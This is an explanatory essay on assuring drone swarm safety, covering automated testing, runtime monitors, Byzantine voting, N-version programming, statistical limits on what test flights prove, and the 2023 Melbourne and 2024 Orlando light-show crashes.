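Automated tools can also write the tests. *Mission (Im)Possible* (2026) describes a system that suggests possible flaws in the autopilots of single drones and turns them into simulator tests. In a sample of 50 suggested flaws, it produced a working test for 36 on the first attempt and for 46 within three attempts. Testers can therefore check many more suspected flaws, although a working test may well show that the flaw doesn't exist.

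### What an unsuccessful search is worth

If a search finds a failure, the simulated swarm has a fault. Anyone can repeat the run, and if real drones fail in the same way, the failure is not just an artifact of the simulator. A search that finds no failure is much harder to interpret, as Yao, Dash and Pattabiraman (2026) found in *Framework for Discovering GPS Spoofing Attacks in Drone Swarms*.

One study looked for flaws in which a false satellite position for one drone makes a different drone crash. The false position sends the first drone off course, and a neighbour follows to keep the formation together. If the rule for staying together outweighs the rule for avoiding obstacles, the neighbour can hit an obstacle. The false positions were close enough to the true ones to pass for ordinary satellite errors, so similar crashes might happen without an attacker.

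Yao and colleagues' first tool, SwarmFuzzGraph, estimated which drones had the most influence and tested those first. It found failures in 48.8 per cent of missions using the Vicsek algorithm and in none using Olfati-Saber, so by its own rules the Olfati-Saber missions were resilient. Yao and colleagues then built SwarmFuzzBinary, which observes how each drone actually reacts to another's false position. It found failures in 519 of 600 Olfati-Saber missions, including nearly all of the 15-drone missions. The algorithm had not changed, so the earlier result showed only that the first tool was unsuitable for it.

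The Vicsek algorithm had performed well in flights with 30 real drones, but those flights had not ruled out such flaws either. The simulations left out wind and sensor noise, so the percentages may not carry over to real swarms.

To draw a conclusion from an unsuccessful search, one has to know how likely the search was to miss a fault. For k independent random tests, that chance is (1 − q)ᵏ, where q is the fraction of all possible tests that would reveal the fault. *Scenario-Based Risk Certificates for Multi-Property Vulnerability Discovery in Parametric MDPs* (2026) adds up these probabilities for several requirements. If all of them matter equally, the expected number of violations still undiscovered is

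(1 − q₁)ᵏ + (1 − q₂)ᵏ + … + (1 − qₘ)ᵏ.

Suppose a swarm has three faults. One test in 100 would reveal the first, one in 1,000 the second and one in 100,000 the third. A thousand tests will almost certainly find the first, but will miss the second 37 per cent of the time and the third 99 per cent of the time. On average, about 1.36 faults remain undiscovered. Ten thousand tests reduce this only to about 0.9, because they usually miss the third fault too.

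In practice, nobody knows these fractions, and guided tools don't choose their tests independently. *Assurance in Software Testing* (Böhme, 2018) reports that practitioners already ask what assurance they get from a fuzzing campaign that exposes no bugs. *STADS* (2018) proposes borrowing a method ecologists use to estimate how many species they haven't seen. If n random tests produce s kinds of behaviour that appear exactly once, the chance that the next test produces a new kind is roughly s/n. With 12 such kinds in 10,000 tests, that chance is about 0.12 per cent.

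For a swarm, someone first has to define what counts as a new kind of behaviour, since lines of code are a poor measure. The estimate also applies only to the tester's own random tests. *An Upper Bound on the Probability* (2026) points out that a fuzzer's chance of hitting a bug gives no information about how people use the software. A situation that comes up once in a million simulated tests might occur every evening at a particular harbour. Results also vary between campaigns, as *Robustness-Aware Evaluation and Enhancement of Mutation-Based Fuzzing for Bug Discovery* (2026) emphasises, so several separate campaigns are more informative than one.

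Testers can measure part of what a search misses. Jung and colleagues placed an outside drone at points 20 centimetres apart throughout the simulated space, which gave them a nearly complete list of the swarm's response patterns. In 24 hours, SwarmFlawFinder covered 63.5 per cent of these patterns on average, missing more than a third, while the unguided version covered 28.5 per cent.

Another option is to plant known faults and count how many the tool finds. The back-door finder *ROSA* found all 17 back doors in its test collection, ten of which were artificial, but a tool that misses 16 per cent of back doors would still find all 17 about one time in twenty. This calculation applies only if real back doors resemble the ones in the collection.

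A guided search loses its main advantage when malicious code has a secret trigger. RSFuzz can work towards a collision because the margin shrinks as two drones get closer. If hidden code waits for a particular 64-digit binary number, a message with 63 correct digits has no more effect on the swarm than one with none, so the score can't guide the search. Hidden code might also stay inactive whenever it detects a simulator, for example because every message arrives on time. This is a good reason to run part of the search on the real onboard computers and radios, where the code would find fewer signs of a simulator.

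## What monitors and voting during operation can guarantee

Hidden code that stays inactive in every test must eventually act to do harm, and a program that watches the robot in operation, called a runtime monitor, may catch it then. Some monitors only raise an alarm. Others can take control of the robot, an arrangement called runtime assurance.

### How a small program can overrule a large one

In May 2016, a runtime assurance system saved a student pilot over Arizona. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) recounts that the student passed out in a hard turn, and the F-16 fell from more than 17,000 feet to less than 8,000 in under ten seconds. The instructor, watching from another aircraft, radioed the student three times to recover. The F-16's automatic ground collision avoidance system then levelled the wings and pulled up, less than 3,000 feet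 above the ground.

The pilot was the main controller in this case, but a complicated autopilot or a learned model could fill the same role. The monitor checks the main controller's commands before the aircraft carries them out and replaces unsafe ones with commands from a simple backup controller, which only has to keep the aircraft out of danger.

The monitor has to act early enough for the backup to keep the system within its limit. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour, which hasn't hit the wall yet but can no longer brake in time. If a drone has the reaction time and brakes assumed in the proof of the two-metre rule but flies at 10 metres per second, it needs 11 metres to stop, so its monitor must step in at least that far from a boundary.

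This arrangement suits software that changes often. A monitor for the 11-metre rule is far simpler than the program that plans the mission, so engineers have a better chance of proving it correct. The maker can then update the mission software every month without repeating the proof. But Hobbs and colleagues warn that the guarantee is lost if the real aircraft differs significantly from the model behind the monitor. They also don't regard a monitor as a substitute for confidence in the main controller.

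The backup controller normally needs its own proof. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) showed that checks during operation can replace that proof. The researchers applied the method to groups of robots and groups of F-16s, and it prevented collisions among the aircraft even though the neural networks flying them sometimes gave unsafe commands.

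A monitor also has an advantage over testing in stopping malicious code. It checks what the robot is about to do, so nobody has to guess what triggers the code. If hidden code steers a drone towards a forbidden area, the monitor can stop it whether the trigger was a date or a 64-digit number. This works only for limits that somebody has written down, and only if the malicious code can't change the monitor or bypass its commands. A separate chip or a kernel like seL4 can protect the monitor's memory, but if the monitor gets its position from the same satellite receiver as the autopilot, a false position from that receiver will affect both.

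### Eight drones that check one another's paths

The best outdoor evidence for such monitors in a swarm comes from Phillips, Tran and Bradley (2026), in *Robust Safety Assurance for Robotic Swarms Using Decentralized Collision Verification*. They surveyed 330 recent research papers on robot groups and found that only 8 per cent included any outdoor experiment, and only 1 per cent flew more than three drones outdoors. Their own swarm had eight identical quadcopters, each with a cheap Raspberry Pi computer and a low-power radio. Every half second, each drone went through these steps:

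1. Compute: from its position and speed, the drone works out its reachable set for the next four seconds, in the form of a box that should contain every position it will pass through.
2. Broadcast: it sends the box to the other drones, with the time of the calculation.
3. Check: when another drone's box arrives, it discards the box if the four seconds are already over. Otherwise it tests whether the two boxes overlap.
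4. Brake: if they overlap, the drone stops and hovers until the ground station gives the all-clear.

Suppose a drone flies at 5 metres per second and its position may be wrong by 1.5 metres, the figure Phillips and colleagues used. If the error in its speed is ignored, the box reaches from 1.5 metres behind the drone to 21.5 metres ahead (4 seconds of flight at 5 metres per second, plus 1.5 metres). Two such drones flying straight at each other will detect that their boxes overlap when they are 43 metres apart, about 4.3 seconds before they would meet.

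Two simplifications make the calculation fast enough for a small computer. First, the published equation assumes that the drone keeps its current speed and direction, so the "reachable" set leaves out some places the drone could reach. A sharp turn can take it outside its box until the next calculation half a second later. Second, one box covers the whole four seconds, which makes the set larger than necessary, so two drones brake even if they would cross the same spot three seconds apart.

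In tests, the ground station interrupted a tracking mission and ordered all the drones to the same point at the same height. The monitors detected all 140 impending collisions, on average 3.2 seconds in advance, and the drones avoided every one. Only six of the flights had all eight drones in the air.

The first round of flights also exposed a fault in the monitor. It was supposed to spend no more than 5 milliseconds on each box, refining the result until the time ran out, but it sometimes took 16. It began another refinement whenever any time was left, without checking whether there was enough to finish. Phillips and colleagues made it predict how long the next refinement would take, which brought the worst case down to 5.3 milliseconds. The overrun did no harm here, but it shows that even a "small trusted program" needs checking.

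### Whether five messages are enough

On average, each drone received only about 60 per cent of the boxes it should have. Phillips and colleagues call this loss rate dangerously high for a safety system and argue that repetition makes up for it. If each message has a 40 per cent chance of being lost, the chance that at least one of five arrives is

1 − 0.4⁵ ≈ 0.99.

This is correct if each loss is independent of the others. Suppose instead that the radio works perfectly 60 per cent of the time and fails completely for the other 40 per cent, in stretches of about a minute. The average loss is the same, but the chance of missing five messages in a row is now close to 40 per cent, because five consecutive messages usually fall within the same stretch. A hill between two drones could produce this pattern, and a jammer certainly could, so the 99 per cent figure can't be relied on for a swarm under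 attack.

Delay weakens the claim further. In the second round of flights, most messages took 0.3 to 0.5 seconds, but the slowest to reach each drone took between 1.9 and 2.8 seconds. If messages leave every half second and each takes 2.8 seconds, only three can arrive within the four-second horizon. The chance of receiving at least one then falls to 94 per cent, with little or no time left to brake.

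The paper's formula for choosing the interval between messages wrongly adds the radio delay to the four-second horizon, although the preceding step in the derivation subtracts it. With a delay of 2.8 seconds, the formula gives an interval of 1.7 seconds instead of 0.3. An engineer who relied on the printed formula would send messages far too rarely.

The experiment may also have been easier than an ordinary near miss, because when eight drones converge on one point, each has up to seven others whose boxes can warn it. If messages are lost independently, the chance of missing all seven warnings in one round is 0.4⁷, or about 0.2 per cent. When only two drones are on a collision course, each depends on a single sender, and the chance of missing the warning is 40 per cent.

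### How many drones the system could handle

Each drone has to compute its own box and check the boxes of all the others within half a second. Phillips and colleagues calculated from the time these tasks took that the onboard computer could handle a swarm of up to 3,968 drones. They present this as a limit on computing alone and say the radio network would fail in a much smaller swarm.

Even as a limit on computing, the number is fragile. The formula is

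N ≤ (T − t_own) / t_other + 1,

where T is the half second available, t_own is the time for a drone's own box and t_other is the time to decode and check one from another drone. The slowest times published for the first round of flights give about 3,400 drones. Those for the second round give about 630, mainly because the slowest overlap check took 0.71 milliseconds instead of 0.012. A certifier who wanted to know how many drones could fly safely should therefore use neither 3,968 nor 630, but the largest swarm that has flown with acceptable message delays, which so far is eight.

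### When reports are missing

In the published procedure, a drone assumes that there is no collision ahead unless it receives a box that overlaps its own. If the message containing that box is lost, the drone keeps assuming that there is no collision ahead. Phillips and colleagues write that when a message arrives too late, the drone's safety is at best "uncertain", but the program has no "uncertain" result.

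A monitor should report "safe", "unsafe" or "unknown". "Safe" would mean that a current box from every other drone has arrived and none overlaps. If even one box is missing, the monitor should report "unknown", because the silent drone could be anywhere it has had time to reach. A drone with a top speed of 10 metres per second could be 40 metres from its last reported position after four seconds of silence. The monitor also needs a list of the drones in the air to detect that a report is missing.

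Deciding what the drone should do about "unknown" is the hard part. Braking every time would ground the swarm, since with 40 per cent of messages lost, a drone fails to hear from at least one of its seven neighbours in 97 per cent of rounds. Braking only after five misses in a row from the same neighbour is more practical, but at any given moment there is still about a 7 per cent chance that at least one of the seven has been silent for that long, assuming independent losses. A better approach is to let a silent drone's last box grow with time and brake only when the box gets too close. This keeps widely spaced drones flying, but it makes close formations, which are often the reason for having a swarm, difficult with radios that lose this many messages.

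The flight log should also record "unknown" results. If it shows only alarms, an inspector can't tell whether all the drones kept their distance for an hour or the radios were off.

### Limits that belong to the whole group

Collision monitors work well locally because the particular robots that might collide can check their distance from each other. In *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020), Mehmood, Stoller and colleagues give each robot its own monitor and backup controller. They prove that the whole group is safe if every robot keeps to its local safety condition. They tried the method on flocks, ground rovers and a small power grid.

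Other limits are harder to divide. Suppose a flight corridor over a town may hold at most ten drones. Nine are inside when three more arrive from different directions. Each of the three counts nine drones, finds room for one more, and enters. Every monitor has applied its rule correctly, but the corridor now holds twelve drones.

One repair is to create ten digital permits and let a drone enter the corridor only if it holds one. Each drone can check this rule for itself, and the group stays within its limit as long as nobody can copy a permit. If a drone crashes with its permit, the corridor's capacity drops to nine. The other drones could issue a replacement, but if the missing drone has only lost contact with them, eleven permits will be in use. The designer has to choose between wasting space and risking going over the limit, much as with any shared record in a divided swarm.

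A group can also stay within every safety limit and still fail at its task. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) points out that existing monitors focus on a single vehicle and its next manoeuvre. The paper proposes checking whether a command still leaves the vehicle able to finish its mission, for example, with enough budget left to reach the remaining checkpoints. A search swarm would need the same check for the whole group, because drones that keep braking for one another may run out of battery before covering the area.

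### How many liars a vote can tolerate

The drones in the outdoor experiment treated every box they received as accurate. A faulty drone could have stopped the whole swarm by reporting a box the size of the field, or caused a collision by reporting one far from its real position. Engineers call a robot Byzantine if it may behave arbitrarily, including by sending false or contradictory messages. The term covers both malicious and accidental faults because the other robots often can't tell a malicious robot from one with a dirty sensor.

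The name comes from a puzzle by Lamport, Shostak and Pease (1982). A commanding general sends an order to lieutenants, but some of them, or the commander, may be traitors. All the loyal lieutenants must obey the same order, and if the commander is loyal, they must obey the order the commander sent.

Three robots can't reliably agree on a leader's order if one of them, including the leader, may be Byzantine. Suppose the leader tells robot A to go left, and robot B tells A that the leader told it to go right. A can't tell whether B is lying or the leader gave them different orders. Since A has to go left if the leader is honest, it must go left whenever it receives these messages. But if the leader is the liar, B was told to go right and hears from A that A was told to go left. By the same reasoning, B must go right, so the two honest robots go different ways.

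In general, tolerating f Byzantine robots takes at least 3f + 1 robots in all. A swarm of eight can therefore tolerate at most two, because three would require ten. According to Imperial College London's lecture notes on the problem, the standard solution also assumes that every message arrives correctly, which was far from true of the drones above.

Digital signatures would solve the three-robot puzzle, because B couldn't forge an order from the leader. But if messages can be delayed for an unknown time, the bound applies even with signatures. In the eight-robot case, two robots may never answer, so the others can't wait for more than six votes. Any two sets of six robots out of eight share at least four members. At most two of those are Byzantine, so at least two honest robots belong to both sets, and they won't support contradictory decisions. With three Byzantine robots, the swarm could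 wait for only five votes. Two sets of five might share just two members, and both could be Byzantine and tell each set something different.

### Swarms that keep a blockchain

Marco Dorigo's group at the Université Libre de Bruxelles has built such voting into real robots using a blockchain, a shared record that every robot stores and that is very hard to alter. In *Robot swarms neutralize harmful Byzantine robots using a blockchain-based token economy* by Strobel, Pacheco and Dorigo (2023), 24 small wheeled robots estimated how much of a floor was white. The true figure was 25 per cent, but up to nine robots always reported zero.

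A robot had to deposit digital tokens to submit an estimate. A program on the blockchain rewarded estimates close to the group's current average and rejected the rest, so the liars ran out of tokens and could no longer take part. With nine liars, a plain average of one report per robot would have been about 15.6 per cent. The swarm's median error stayed below 2.2 percentage points. In simulations with up to 120 robots, a quarter of them liars, the median error stayed below 3 percentage points.

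Nine out of 24 is more than the 3f + 1 bound allows, since 24 robots can tolerate only seven faulty ones. The result doesn't contradict the bound, because the attack was simple. The nine robots always reported the same false floor colours and didn't attack the blockchain, which needs only a majority of the robots to agree on its contents. Strobel and colleagues acknowledge that smarter robots could get round their rules.

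*Swarm Oracle* (Pacheco, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) tested attackers that worked together. Twelve real robots had to agree on the colour of a landmark while up to four of them reported false landmarks, refused to vote or blocked the others' view. The swarm decided only after robots holding more than two-thirds of the tokens at stake had voted. A higher threshold would let attackers holding less than a third of the tokens block every decision by not voting, while a lower one would make it easier for attackers to win the vote. At a threshold of half, for example, they could win with just over a quarter of the tokens.

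None of the 200 runs with real robots ended in a wrong agreement. In 400 longer simulated runs with four attackers each, the attackers took over in five of them, ending with more than 60 per cent of the tokens. Pacheco and colleagues explain that with four attackers, a single honest robot's mistake can tip the vote. The 3f + 1 bound allows only three attackers among twelve robots, so these simulated runs slightly exceeded it.

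The Brussels group has since found how to defeat its own 2023 filter, which accepts any report within 10 percentage points of the average. In simulations by Zakir and colleagues, cleverer attackers reported about 9 points below the average. The filter accepted their reports, the average fell, and the attackers then reported 9 points below the new average. Zakir and colleagues therefore let each robot use its own private method to decide whom to accuse, and the swarm removes any robot accused by at least half of the robots.

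The voting system worked much better when newcomers had to submit ten valid estimates, instead of one, before they could vote. In one test, attackers kept joining a healthy swarm of 12. When ten estimates were required, the attackers reached as much as 80 per cent of the swarm but fell to less than a third by the end, after new ones had stopped arriving. When only one was required, they voted out the honest robots and took over. Under both rules, some honest robots were also removed by mistake. In a repeat of the test with eight real robots, run once for each of four settings, the number of attackers changed in much the same way as in simulation.

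These votes are too slow to prevent collisions. The twelve robots in the long simulations averaged six minutes to reach their first agreement and 3.7 minutes to reach each later one. A swarm could use voting to agree on which areas it has searched or to choose which member to expel, but it would still need a fast local monitor to keep its robots apart.

### Why identical software defeats the bound

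The 3f + 1 bound depends only on how many robots are faulty, whatever the cause. Three unrelated faults among eight robots may be very unlikely, but one hidden fault in their shared software image can make all eight faulty at once, and no voting rule can tolerate that. The robots may all make the same mistake and therefore agree, in which case a monitor that looks for disagreement will find nothing wrong.

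The same applies to the monitors. Eight copies of one monitor have the same errors, and attestation would confirm only that the copies are identical. As expected, the overrun in the outdoor experiment affected all eight drones.

Pacheco and colleagues want their swarms to include robots from different owners, partly so that no single party's design or programming can bias the result. Software engineers have long used the same idea in N-version programming, where several teams independently write the same program, all the versions run together, and the system uses the majority answer. If three versions fail independently and each is wrong once in a thousand times, two of them are wrong together about three times in a million.

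### Whether independent programmers make independent mistakes

The best-known test of that assumption is Knight and Leveson's *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, from the mid-1980s. Twenty-seven students at two American universities each wrote a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. They worked from the same carefully corrected specification and weren't allowed to discuss the task. Each program had to pass 200 tests before Knight and Leveson ran all 27 on a million random inputs.

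Six of the programs never failed, and the worst was right more than 99 per cent of the time. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, compared with about 127 if the failures had been independent. On two inputs, eight programs failed together.

Some of the shared mistakes were subtle. Four programmers compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which is correct in theory but can give the wrong answer when a computer rounds the numbers. More than one forgot that three points can lie on a straight line in two different ways. In both cases the specification was clear, but the programmers had found the same parts difficult.

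Supporters of N-version programming, chiefly Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA and several former students, objected that the programmers were students working without a proper development method and that the testing was inadequate. They argued that a more rigorous process would have removed most of the shared faults. Knight and Leveson answered in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that their programs failed less often than those in the critics' own experiments, wherever the critics had published failure rates. They also pointed out that the critics had counted faults without testing whether failures were independent. A later NASA study, co-written by one of the critics, tested for independence in 20 programs developed with a method close to the one the critics recommended, and it reached the same conclusion as Knight and Leveson.

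The reply seems convincing on independence, but it doesn't show that diversity is useless, and Knight and Leveson never claimed it did. In their experiment, a single program failed on average about once in 1,400 inputs, and a vote among three failed about once in 25,000. That is a large improvement, though the vote would have failed only about once in a million inputs if the programs had failed independently. In the NASA study, voting reduced failures by a factor of about 30.

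AI has made extra versions cheap to produce. In June 2026, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated the experiment with AI coding agents from five companies, which wrote 69 programs in three languages from the original specification. According to The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026), 21 of the programs failed the acceptance test. The table compares how many inputs made two or more programs fail with how many would be expected to if the programs failed independently.

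| Programs | Expected | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| Students, Pascal | 127 | 1,255 |
| AI agents, Pascal | 6 | 426 |
| AI agents, Python | 57 | 424 |
| AI agents, Rust | 6 | 424 |

The AI-written programs failed together less often than the students' programs, but still far more often than expected in every language. The actual numbers were almost the same for all three languages, which suggests that changing the language did little to make the mistakes differ. A swarm maker who asked five AI systems for five versions of a local rule would probably get some protection, but much less than multiplying the failure rates would imply.

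The maker also cannot measure the protection precisely enough for the most demanding uses. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no experiment can justify the assumption of independence at the extremely low failure rates these uses require. For commercial aircraft, Hobbs and colleagues note that the limit can be one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours.

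Software diversity may help more against malicious code than against honest mistakes, because a saboteur at one supplier doesn't automatically control another supplier's software. But there must be enough suppliers. If three suppliers each provide the software for a third of a swarm, one dishonest supplier controls a third of the robots, which is too many for the 3f + 1 bound. With four suppliers and eight robots, each supplier controls two robots, which is the most the bound allows.

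This holds only if the suppliers have nothing important in common. If all four use the same positioning library or radio chip, someone who tampers with that part can still affect all eight robots. The four programs also have to use the same message format and voting rules, so a mistake in either would affect all four programs, even if the suppliers worked independently.

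## What test flights and accidents show

Test flights use the real software, radios and motors in real air, so they avoid many of the assumptions that make proofs and simulations doubtful. But a swarm can make only a limited number of flights before someone has to decide whether to trust it, and a clean record over those flights establishes little.

### What a run of successes is worth

Suppose every test has the same chance of failure, p, and no test influences another. The chance that n tests all succeed is (1 − p)ⁿ. After n successes, a tester can ask how large p could be before such a clean record became surprising. By convention, a result is surprising if it had less than a 5 per cent chance of happening, so the limit is the value of p for which

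(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

When p is small, the natural logarithm of 1 − p is close to −p, and the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, so the limit is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

| Independent tests without a failure | Failure rate could still be as high as |
|---|---|
| 6 | 39% |
| 32 | 8.9% |
| 140 | 2.1% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

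In the outdoor experiment with up to eight quadcopters, Phillips and colleagues tried to force 140 collisions, and the collision monitors detected all of them. A monitor that misses one collision in 47 on average would still have about a 5 per cent chance of detecting all 140.

The figure of 2.1 per cent also assumes 140 separate trials, which is doubtful. Phillips and colleagues give 140 as the number of individual drone flights too, and in one place they say those flights came from six swarm deployments. Drones in the air together share the same weather, radio conditions and software. The ground station also sent them all to the same point with a single command, so eight drones that braked in time may count as only one success. In the extreme case, where everything within a deployment succeeds or fails together, there were only six trials, and the failure rate could be as high as 39 per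 cent. The right figure is probably between the two.

The researchers changed the monitor between the two rounds of flights to make it meet its deadline, so the earlier flights are, strictly speaking, evidence about a different program. If half the attempts came after the change, the limit for the newer version is 4.2 per cent, even if all the attempts were independent.

A single failure in n tests raises the limit to about 4.7/n. If the engineers then repair the fault, they should start counting again from zero rather than drop the failure and keep the earlier successes, which is tempting once the fault is gone. The repaired program is a new one, and the repair may have introduced another fault, as happened when two fixes to the Adaptive Swarm algorithm left the simulated drones stuck.

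### Why tests cannot confirm very low failure rates

The limit for commercial aircraft is one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. By the rule of three, confirming that limit would take about 3 billion hours without a failure. One aircraft would need to fly for about 342,000 years. Five hundred drones flying day and night would need 684 years, assuming each hour they flew together counted as 500 independent hours. If the maker released new software every month, more than 4 million drones would have to fly continuously to finish the test before the next version came out.

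Butler and Finelli considered ways round this problem. Engineers can extrapolate from how the time between failures grows as they repair faults, but when failures are this rare, collecting enough of them to establish a trend also takes far too long. Combining several versions of the software doesn't help either, since nobody can confirm by experiment that the versions fail independently at such low rates.

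Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini, two British-based specialists in software reliability, reached a similar conclusion in 1993 by asking how confident a clean record should make someone about the future. A simple version of their argument starts from complete ignorance, with every value of p equally likely. After n successes, the chance that the next m tests also succeed is then

(n + 1) / (n + m + 1).

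After 140 successes, the chance of another 140 in a row is 141/281, or about one half. More generally, a period without failure gives only about an even chance of a second failure-free period of the same length. To be 99 per cent sure of 140 more successes, one would already need nearly 13,900.

Anyone who tests a system for a thousand hours and is then confident about a billion hours of operation must have been almost as confident before the tests. That confidence has to come from other evidence, such as a proof or a good record with similar systems, and Littlewood and Strigini doubted that any such evidence was strong enough.

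These arguments apply to extreme reliability targets, which many swarms don't need to meet. Supporting a claim that fewer than one flight in a thousand fails takes about 3,000 flights without a failure, which an operator making ten flights a day could complete in ten months. That might be enough for small drones over an empty field, where a crash costs money but hurts nobody. Safety there depends mostly on keeping people out of the area.

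### Conditions the tests leave out

The rule of three also assumes that flights in service resemble the tests. Suppose 5 per cent of service flights take place in conditions that no test included, such as stronger wind. The tests provide no information about those flights, so in the worst case they all fail. With 140 successful tests, the limit on the overall failure rate becomes

0.95 × 2.1% + 5% ≈ 7%.

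More tests of the same kind can reduce the first part of this sum but not the second, so they cannot bring the limit below 5 per cent.

For an accidental fault, testers can estimate how often untested conditions occur, for example from weather records. They cannot do this for malicious code, because the adversary chooses the trigger and can wait for the most important flight. The tests therefore put no upper limit on the chance that this flight fails.

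### How little outdoor evidence there is

Published research includes few flights to which these calculations could be applied. Phillips and colleagues surveyed 330 papers from five years of four academic conferences, and only about three involved flying more than three drones outdoors. That sample largely leaves out companies and armed forces, which may have flown far more without publishing the results.

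Most of the other papers rely on simulation or on indoor laboratories, where cameras track each robot precisely and the robots communicate over local Wi-Fi. Phillips and colleagues argue that this removes uncertain positions and weak radios, two of the most important difficulties of flying outdoors. Their simulator delivered every message, but the real radios lost about 40 per cent. Their first version of the method was written in Python, a fairly slow programming language, and couldn't keep up.

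The flights also revealed a difference between drones with the same hardware, software and settings. In one test with all eight drones, the slowest messages for two of them took 0.89 and 0.97 seconds, compared with about 0.6 seconds for the other six. The researchers did not investigate the cause. A tester who had measured only one of the six faster drones would have underestimated the worst delay by a third or more.

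Accidents provide another kind of evidence because they happen in conditions nobody chose for a test. The accidents with the best public records are mostly from light shows, in which the fleet follows a script.

### Melbourne, July 2023

A crew from the Australian Traffic Network planned to fly 500 drones over Victoria Harbour in Melbourne on the evening of 14 July 2023. The night before, they took ten drones to the site to test part of the show, mainly to check for radio interference. The wind was well above the drones' limit of 8 metres per second, so the crew only had them rise to 10 metres, hover and land. The test went well, with little interference, and led the crew to discover that the launch position in the program was wrong.

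The show would send fifty times as many drones as the test to a height of 126 metres. The crew had cut the test short because of wind, which then caused the show to fail. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau's final report, *Control issues and ditching involving RPA swarm of 500 Damoda Newton 2.2* (2025), reconstructs what happened almost second by second, largely from a recording of the pilot's screen.

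| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 18:17 | Last wind reading at ground level, 7 metres per second |
| 18:30:15 | The pilot starts the launch, with a ten-second countdown |
| About 18:30:40 | 45 drones report errors |
| 18:31:11 | The fleet automatically sets off for the show area |
| By 18:31:41 | More than half the drones report errors |
| 18:31:43 | The pilot orders the drones to hold position, but hasn't selected any drones |
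| 18:31:48 | A second order to hold position gets through |
| 18:31:55 | The pilot notices one drone flying away, and the copilot later switches off its motors |
| 18:32:30 to 18:32:50 | The ground station loses contact with almost 400 drones |

The fleet lost 427 of its 500 drones in the harbour, and divers recovered 236 of them. The wind had reached 18.5 metres per second, more than twice the limit. Each drone was following a timed series of positions, planned to keep it about 1.5 metres from its neighbours, and had no sensors for avoiding them. Once the wind pushed drones out of place, they collided, and some from the upper layers fell into the layers below.

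The drones came down despite the order to hold position. According to the manufacturer's analysis, motors ran at full power and drones tilted by up to 53 degrees, but the drones could no longer produce enough lift to stay up. The ATSB report's summary attributes most of the descents to failsafe modes, but its detailed analysis says that most drones were still trying to hover when contact ended, which suggests that the wind forced them down. Holding position was a safe response only in winds the drones could withstand. The drones lost contact late in the sequence, presumably as they reached the water, so the loss of contact probably resulted from the failure rather than causing it.

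A recent version of the ground station's software estimated wind speed from the drones' tilt and motor speed and displayed it in a corner of the screen. The estimate passed the limit within about twenty seconds of the launch command, while the fleet was still above the launch site. Neither pilot knew the display existed, and the software had no alarm for it. A simple runtime monitor that compared the estimate with the limit could have detected the problem before the fleet moved off.

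The ATSB recommended such an alarm but did not list its absence as a cause, because it couldn't establish whether an alarm would have worked for pilots who had never noticed the display. The manufacturer said adding one was technically possible. The pilot said they would probably have ended the show if they had known the wind speed.

The pilot had reason to be concerned about the wind before launch, and told the copilot that nobody had measured it at the altitude where the drones would fly. The company's wind plan allowed the crew to send up a single drone to check, but the checklists didn't mention this option and the crew didn't know about it. A boat's mast near the launch site had also forced the pilot to move the show, which took 18 of the last 30 minutes before launch. The harbour was closed to boats for only 15 minutes, and the client and the company's new managers were waiting.

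Past success probably made the decision to launch easier. The pilot had flown 32 training flights and shows, with between 10 and 1,050 drones, and the company had never cancelled a show because of wind. In its review afterwards, the company noted the pilot's "significant confidence" in the fleet. But 32 successes are consistent with a failure rate of almost 9 per cent, even if every flight takes place in similar conditions, and they provide hardly any evidence about wind at twice the limit.

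### How investigators looked for sabotage

The ATSB also considered whether someone had interfered with the Melbourne drones. To check for false satellite signals, investigators compared the positions on the pilot's screen with footage from security cameras around the harbour. The two matched, so the drones had not been calculating false positions.

Investigators then looked for signs that an outsider had taken control. The ground station showed no unexpected commands or changes of flight mode. The investigators also reasoned that drones with new orders would probably not have reported being out of position, because they would have been where those orders sent them.

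These checks are good evidence against outside interference, but they would be much weaker evidence against malicious code in the drones' own software. Such code would need no outside command and could write false entries in the flight log. The logs also came only from drones that hadn't gone underwater, at most 73 of the 500, and the company that analysed the logs had made both the drones and the ground station software.

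Other evidence supports the explanation in this case, leaving little reason for suspicion. Cameras showed flags fully extended in the wind, and an airport about 11 kilometres away recorded gusts of 25 to 30 knots (13 to 15 metres per second). If a swarm crashed on a calm night with no obvious cause, investigators would need evidence that didn't depend on the suspect software, such as independent tracking of the drones and an untouched copy of the software image.

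### Orlando, December 2024

On 21 December 2024, drones from a 500-drone light show by the company Sky Elements collided soon after takeoff at Lake Eola in Orlando, and one struck a seven-year-old boy in the face and chest. FOX 35 Orlando's *Orlando drone show errors led to Lake Eola crash* (2026) reports that this drone was travelling at about 45 miles per hour when it hit the boy, who needed open-heart surgery. Wind does not explain the accident, as an airport two nautical miles away recorded only 6 knots.

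The *Aviation Investigation Preliminary Report* from the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US accident investigator, describes a drone show in which about five drones would not accept their launch data shortly before the start. The crew restarted the whole fleet and removed two drones that still had problems. All the others showed green, but after takeoff the layers rose unevenly. The company then found that nobody had sent the drones the file with their final flight paths, and that the show's position was rotated by 7 degrees.

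However, the NTSB's final report, from September 2026, gives the probable cause as the pilot's failure to place the centre of the show over the real launch site. According to WDBO's *NTSB* (2026), the centre was about 5 metres off, which made the software assign drones to the wrong flight paths, and several crossed during takeoff. A correction to the centre had also reached only 498 of the 500 drones. The wrong heading moved the flight area about 18 metres closer to the spectators.

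Seven degrees may sound small, but rotating a show by that angle moves a point 150 metres from the centre by

2 × 150 × sin(3.5°) ≈ 18 metres.

As far as the published findings show, the drones' flight software followed its settings, so an inspector could have read every line without finding the cause. Checking the planned paths for collisions might not have helped either, because a check that used the wrong centre would have compared the wrong positions.

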